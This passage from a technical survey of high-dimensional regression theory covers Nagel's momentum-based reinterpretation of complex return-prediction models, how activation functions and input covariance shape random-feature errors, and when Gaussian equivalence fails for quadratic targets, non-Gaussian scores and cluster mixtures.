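Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, uses the kernel to derive a second link to recent returns. The ridgeless forecast of a very wide model is a weighted sum of the returns in the window, with weights that depend on how similar each month's predictors are to the current ones.

For example, suppose the training window is two months and the kernel similarity is 0.5 between consecutive months and 0.4 between months two apart. The minimum-norm fit then puts a weight of 0.4 on the latest return and 0.2 on the one before, regardless of what those returns were. If the predictors become more volatile and all squared distances double, the Gaussian kernel squares the similarities to 0.25 and 0.16, and the weights fall to about 0.22 and 0.10. Because the weights are positive, trading on the forecast is a momentum strategy, which bets that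 recent returns will continue, and the bets are smaller when the predictors are volatile.

Every ridge regression, including one that learns well, computes the weights it places on past returns without using the returns themselves. With decades of data, however, the months most similar to the current one can lie far in the past, and their returns then carry information about how the market behaves under such conditions. In a 12-month window, the most similar month is usually the last one.

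Nagel imitated the strategy with a rule that applies linearly declining weights to the last 12 returns and divides the result by the average variance of the predictors. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the random-feature model in his replication. Controlling for the rule reduced the model's alpha by about two thirds and made it statistically insignificant. Kelly and colleagues had noted that their strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions, and took this as something the model had learned. In Nagel's account, the holdings shrink because the predictors become more volatile.

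He also changed the data in two ways. First, he added an artificial component to the returns that made them tend to reverse. The model's positions still followed momentum, and its information ratio dropped to −0.19. Second, he kept the real returns and randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This destroys most of the information in the predictors but preserves their persistence and volatility. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

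*Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly and Malamud, 2025), written by two of the three original authors, argues that such challenges have little bearing on the first paper's theory or findings. Kelly and Malamud ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were persistent but had constant volatility, and the model failed on them. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the feature that drives the strategy. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel built his rule after seeing the results it was meant to explain. The historical average avoids that objection because it was a standard benchmark long before those results. The sign-flipping test still leaves one uncertainty, because the predictors' volatility could itself carry information about returns, which a nonlinear model could in principle use.

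### What 12 months can support

Nagel also calculated how well the model could perform if the theory of Kelly and colleagues were exactly right. As in isotropic linear regression, the minimum-norm fit keeps only a share n/N of the squared length of the true coefficients, which is 0.1% for n = 12 and N = 12,000. With the noise level from Kelly and colleagues' numerical examples, the annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02. Even without noise it would be about 0.10, well below the observed information ratio of around 0.30. These figures assume that the signal is spread evenly over uncorrelated features, as in the numerical examples. A signal concentrated in a few strong directions would be easier to learn, but would not fit the argument that thousands of features each contribute a little.

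The data also fit the assumptions of the limit theorems poorly. The theorems let n go to infinity, but 12 months is a small sample for averages to converge. They treat the months as independent, but a predictor with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.99 still has a correlation of 0.90 between the first and last months of the window. They also assume that the noise has constant variance, whereas the volatility of returns changes over time. Dividing by recent volatility reduces this problem but, as Nagel shows, can itself create a small amount of predictability. Features built from the same 15 predictors eventually become redundant, so adding more brings the model closer to a fixed kernel regression without adding information.

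Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their own theorem makes similar assumptions, so their case against the model also rests mainly on the empirical comparisons. The assumption about the test input matters most for overfitting. Fitted noise does little harm in the proportional limit because new inputs are nearly perpendicular to the training inputs. Here the new input is nearly a copy of last month's, so the noise in last month's return directly affects the forecast.

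## What the results assume about data and activation functions

In the proportional limit, the exact formulas depend on the activation function only through a few constants and on the data only through means and covariances, so they are simple enough to evaluate. Some conclusions change when one of the constants is zero, when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, or when the sample size grows faster than the dimension.

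### Linear, even and mixed activations

In the random-feature model on the sphere, μ₁ measures the linear part of the activation and μ\* its nonlinear remainder. Mei and Montanari assume that both are nonzero. This excludes the linear activation u, which has μ\* = 0, and the even activation |u|, which has μ₁ = 0. The ReLU is half the sum of these two and satisfies the assumption, with μ₁ = 0.5 and μ\*² ≈ 0.09.

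The table gives the ridgeless excess error for the earlier example, with a linear target of variance 1, label noise of variance 0.5 and n/d = 3. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1.

| N/d | Linear, u | Even, \|u\| | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.25 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| ∞ | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

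With the linear activation, the model can express only linear functions of the inputs. It can express all of them once N reaches d, and further features do not change its predictions. Because there are three noisy samples per input dimension, the model cannot interpolate at any width, so there is no peak and no second descent. If n is smaller than d, the model can interpolate and the peak at N = n reappears.

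With the even activation, every fitted function is even, and an even function is uncorrelated with a linear target. The excess error is therefore the variance of the target plus the mean square of the prediction, for every n, d and N. The error falls after the peak only because the predictions shrink towards zero, as in the example of stock returns without any signal.

With the ReLU, the model learns the target through the activation's linear part. The nonlinear part adds a self-induced penalty, which gives the widest models a lower error than they would have with the linear activation.

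### The best activation

Wang and Bento (2022), in *Optimal Activation Functions for the Random Features Regression Model*, looked for the activations with the lowest limiting error. Since the error depends only on the constants, many activations are equally good, and Wang and Bento chose the simplest. If simplicity means a small mean squared slope E σ′(G)², the simplest activation with given constants is

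μ₀ + μ₁u ± μ\*(u² − 1)/√2.

The quadratic activation function 0.40 + 0.5u + 0.21(u² − 1) has the same constants as the ReLU, up to rounding, so it gives the same error in the proportional limit. If simplicity means a small mean absolute slope, the simplest activation functions with given constants are linear functions cut off at one or both ends, a family that includes the ReLU.

The best constants depend on the size of the model. For a ridgeless model with N < n, the linear activation has the lowest test error, because the activation affects the error only through b, the share of the linear target that the model retains. The error falls as b grows, and b is largest when there is no nonlinear remainder. The linear activation is also best when n is much larger than both N and d, whatever the noise level.

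For infinitely wide models, the best activation is generally nonlinear. As shown earlier, such a model is equivalent to ridge regression on the original inputs with penalty (d/n)/ζ² + λ/μ₁², where ζ = μ₁/μ\*. The best penalty is (d/n)/ρ, where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio, so at λ = 0 an activation is optimal if ζ² = ρ. In the example above, where ρ = 2, the activation u + (u² − 1)/2 has an excess error of 0.186 at λ = 0, the same as the ReLU with the best λ.

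Choosing the activation can also achieve more than tuning λ. With a fixed activation, a nonnegative λ can only increase the penalty above (d/n)/ζ², whereas a different activation can also reduce it. The gain may be small. In one example of Wang and Bento, the best activation reduces their objective to 0.0217, compared with 0.0220 for the ReLU with the best λ. In a noisier example both give 0.512. (The objective is the test error, to which they can add a term for how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the input.)

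Between these cases, for ridgeless models with N > n and noisy labels, Wang and Bento find that a linear activation is best up to a certain width (N/d = 5 in their example) and a nonlinear one is best beyond it. Here "linear" has to mean the limit as μ\* approaches zero, because the ridgeless error is discontinuous at μ\* = 0. However small the nonlinear part of the activation is, a ridgeless model uses it to fit the label noise, so the error still diverges at N = n. In the example with n/d = 3, the excess error at N/d = 6 is 0.75 for an almost linear activation and 0.25 for an exactly linear one.

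Outside the proportional limit, the constants μ₁ and μ\* no longer determine the error, because the activation's higher-degree terms then affect which parts of the target the model can learn.

### Strong directions and the alignment of the target

High dimension and equal variances are separate assumptions about the inputs. High dimension limits the harm from fitted noise, while equal variances mainly affect how well the model learns the signal. The next table shows minimum-norm linear regression with 1,000 samples and 2,000 inputs. The target has variance 1 and the label noise has variance 0.2. In the first row, all directions have variance 1. In the other rows, 200 strong directions have variance 5.5 and 1,800 weak ones have variance 0.5, so the total variance is the same. The numbers come from the effective-penalty (κ) formula in the section on linear regression.

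| Inputs | Where the target lies | Error from the signal | Error from noise | Excess error, λ = 0 | Excess error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Any direction | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Strong and weak directions | Strong directions only | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Strong and weak directions | Equal coefficients in all directions | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Strong and weak directions | Weak directions only | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

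The last three rows have the same input covariance, but their excess error ranges from 0.25 to 0.87, depending on how much of the target lies along each eigenvector.

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, proved an error formula that accounts for both the covariance and this alignment and also covers other convex losses. In their model, the target depends on one set of Gaussian features and the learner observes another. The covariances within and between the two sets can take any form that satisfies mild conditions. They affect the limiting error through the variance of the true score and through the joint distribution of the eigenvalues of the learner's feature covariance and the target's components along the corresponding eigenvectors. The proof uses the same kind of Gaussian comparison inequality as the exact theory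 of maximum-margin classifiers.

### Gaussian theory with measured covariances

Loureiro and colleagues also conjectured that the Gaussian formula gives the correct errors for many non-Gaussian data sets and feature maps, and they tested it on real images. They used ridge regression with λ = 0.01 to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with four kinds of features:

- the raw pixels,
- random features with the activation erf,
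- the kernel that those random features approach at infinite width,
- a scattering transform, which is a fixed set of wavelet filters for images.

To apply the formula, they estimated the features' covariance from the full data set and calculated the target's alignment from the labels. The predicted learning curves followed the simulated ones, averaged over 10 runs, for all four kinds of features.

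This is good evidence that second moments are nearly sufficient for ridge regression on these images. However, the calculation uses the covariance and labels of the whole data set to predict the error of models trained on parts of it, so it does not predict the error on a new task with only a small sample.

A formula can also agree well with experiments on real images because it averages over the random weights rather than the data. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette take this approach, holding the images fixed, and their formula matched experiments on four image collections. Their theorem compares the vector of one neuron's values on all the images with a Gaussian vector of the same covariance. It therefore applies to non-Gaussian images, but only for the square loss. Loureiro and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the data by replacing the features of each image with Gaussian ones.

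### When the model learns a quadratic function of one direction

Wen and colleagues explain why Gaussian equivalence can fail when n and N grow like d², even if the inputs are standard Gaussian. In the proportional limit, a model learns linear functions of the inputs, which are Gaussian for such inputs. From about d² samples, it learns quadratic functions, which need not be Gaussian.

Their simplest example is ridge regression on all quadratic functions of the inputs. If B is the symmetric matrix of coefficients, the prediction is

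f(x) = (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2.

In the eigenvector basis of B, this is a sum of terms bᵢ(zᵢ² − 1)/√2, where the bᵢ are the eigenvalues and the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. If the target has many small eigenvalues and no large one, the central limit theorem makes the sum approximately Gaussian. But if the target depends on a single direction u, its matrix is uuᵀ and only one term remains:

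h = (z² − 1)/√2, with z = u·x.

This is a shifted and scaled chi-squared variable. It has mean zero and variance one, like a standard normal variable, but it is strongly skewed and never falls below −0.71.

Wen and colleagues find that the fitted function is close to αh plus a Gaussian error. The chi-squared term remains in the limit because ridge regression learns a fixed share α of the target. The rest of the fit is spread over so many directions that it becomes Gaussian.

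If α = 0.5 and the Gaussian error has standard deviation 0.5, replacing h by a standard normal variable leaves the mean squared error at 0.5 but reduces how often the prediction and the target have opposite signs from 29% to 25%. The training loss matters for the same reason. Under the square loss, the fitted coefficients depend mainly on means and covariances, but under the hinge or logistic loss they depend on the whole distribution.

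A random-feature model contains the same term, because feature j includes h multiplied by (wⱼ·u)² and by a constant that depends on the activation function. The sum of (wⱼ·u)⁴ over all N features is about 3N/d². This sum vanishes in the proportional limit, where N grows in proportion to d, but not when N is of order d².

Simulations by Wen and colleagues with d = 50, n = 1,250, ReLU features and λ = 0.001 show when this matters. They compared two targets with the same constant and with quadratic and cubic parts of the same size. One target depended on a single direction, and the other was a random polynomial in all the inputs. The Gaussian theory makes the same predictions for both.

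| Training loss | Test measure | Random polynomial | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Squared error | Gaussian theory correct | Gaussian theory correct |
| Square | Classification error | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Squared error | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Classification error | Correct | Wrong |

The Gaussian theory can also predict the wrong width for the interpolation threshold, as it did in another experiment with n = 1,125 and labels drawn from a logistic model that depended on one direction. For purely random labels, the threshold was still at N = n/2, as in Cover's classical result.

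### The conditional Gaussian repair

The remedy of Wen and colleagues is to keep z = u·x as it is and make only the rest of the features Gaussian. Feature j then becomes

μ₀ + μ₁(wⱼ·u)z + μ₂(wⱼ·u)²(z² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian remainder,

where μ₂ = E[σ(G)(G² − 1)]/√2 and the remainder is independent of z. For a fixed value of z, all the features are Gaussian, so the usual comparison inequality applies. Cui and colleagues used the same idea for networks after one large gradient step. If the target depends on s directions, the repaired model contains s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian quadratic terms.

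The repaired theory matched the simulated errors and separability thresholds. It also reproduced a second descent in logistic regression with d = 40, n = 1,200 and λ = 0.0001, so double descent does not require full Gaussian equivalence. This result does not show that the excess error tends to zero, although Wen and colleagues call it benign overfitting.

They prove that the original and repaired models have the same limiting training and test errors, under conditions that exclude many of these simulations:

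- The activation must be a polynomial, and its linear coefficient μ₁ must shrink slowly as d grows.
- The losses must be smooth, which excludes the hinge loss and the classification error.
- The penalty λ may shrink as d grows, but only slowly, so the theorem does not cover exact interpolation.

For the test error, they also need a differentiability assumption similar to Hu and Lu's. The agreement for ReLU features and the hinge loss therefore suggests that the repair works more widely than they have proved.

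### The same error without Gaussian scores

Gaussian equivalence can mean several things. Yaakoubi and colleagues use "performance universality" to mean that replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance leaves the limiting errors unchanged. Score universality means that the fitted score of a new input is Gaussian. Most proofs for general losses establish or assume score universality, then derive performance universality from it. But performance universality can also hold without score universality.

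Let θ̂ be the fitted coefficients and θ̄ their average over training sets. Yaakoubi and colleagues find that the score θ̂·x of a new input behaves like

θ̄·x + αZ,

where Z is an independent standard normal variable. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when θ̄·x is. If θ̄ is spread over many independent inputs, the central limit theorem makes θ̄·x Gaussian, but if one input with two separate peaks dominates, the score keeps those peaks.

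This description depends on two unproved statements. The equations for θ̄ and α rely on a conjecture that extends the Gaussian comparison inequality to a broad class of non-Gaussian data. The distribution of the score also requires θ̂ to behave like a Gaussian vector. Yaakoubi and colleagues know of no counterexample to the second in the proportional limit and say a proof is in preparation.

For ridge regression on a linear target, their formula for the squared error contains only the mean and covariance of the inputs. It too depends on the conjecture, but a standard random-matrix calculation for centred inputs gives the same result. A small experiment with 50 samples and 30 two-peaked inputs illustrates the difference between errors and scores. The loss was

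(1 − η)(s − y)² + η|s − y|,

where s is the fitted score. At η = 0, Gaussian inputs gave the correct error even though the actual scores were visibly non-Gaussian. For η > 0, they gave the wrong error. The absolute value has a corner, which the smoothness assumptions of the theory exclude, so this is numerical evidence rather than an application of the theorem.

In a second experiment, Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST pixels, with the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. The scores were clearly non-Gaussian, and Gaussian data with the same means and covariances gave substantially different performance. The corrected formula matched the results. Two digits in a class can form two separate clusters, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Gaussian theory therefore does not work for every classification task, even though it works for ridge regression on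 MNIST.

### Mixtures of clusters

Replacing each class by its own Gaussian cluster preserves more structure than using a single Gaussian for all the data, but it can still give the wrong error. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, studied inputs built from independent factors. A fixed number of these factors are informative, with means that depend on the class, and the rest are noise. For smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty, they proved that in the proportional limit the errors match those for Gaussian clusters if every informative factor is Gaussian within each class. The noise factors can have other distributions, because the fitted score combines so many of them that their sum is Gaussian.

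With the square loss, training on the actual data and training on the Gaussian clusters produce classifiers with the same limiting error on any given test set. But the actual data can be easier or harder to classify than the Gaussian data.

Suppose the only informative factor is 1.5y + e, where y is the class and e is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The factor is then 0.5 or 2.5 in one class and −0.5 or −2.5 in the other, so the classes do not overlap. If the fitted score equals this factor plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25, the classification error is about 1.1%. When e is Gaussian with the same variance, the classes overlap and the same classifier has an error of 7.3%. For Gaussian clusters of this type, the square loss is known to be optimal, but Mai and Liao show that other losses can be better when the informative factors are not Gaussian.

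A single Gaussian can replace a whole mixture in some cases. According to Mai and Liao, Gerace and co-workers proved that this leaves the training loss unchanged when the labels are random and independent of the inputs. Pesce and co-workers obtained the same errors for a mixture and a single Gaussian when all clusters have the same covariance and the target direction is uncorrelated with the cluster means. Wen and colleagues report that the replacement fails if the target direction is correlated with the means or if the covariances differ.

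Even for the square loss, matching the covariance is not always enough. Mai and Liao cite work by El Karoui on input vectors that are each multiplied by a separate random factor. The limiting error of ridge regression then depends on the distribution of that factor. In an extreme example, half of the input vectors are set to zero and the variance of the others is doubled. The overall covariance stays the same, but half of the samples contain no information about the coefficients. With four samples per coefficient and isotropic inputs, the excess error of ordinary least squares rises from 0.33τ² to 0.50τ².
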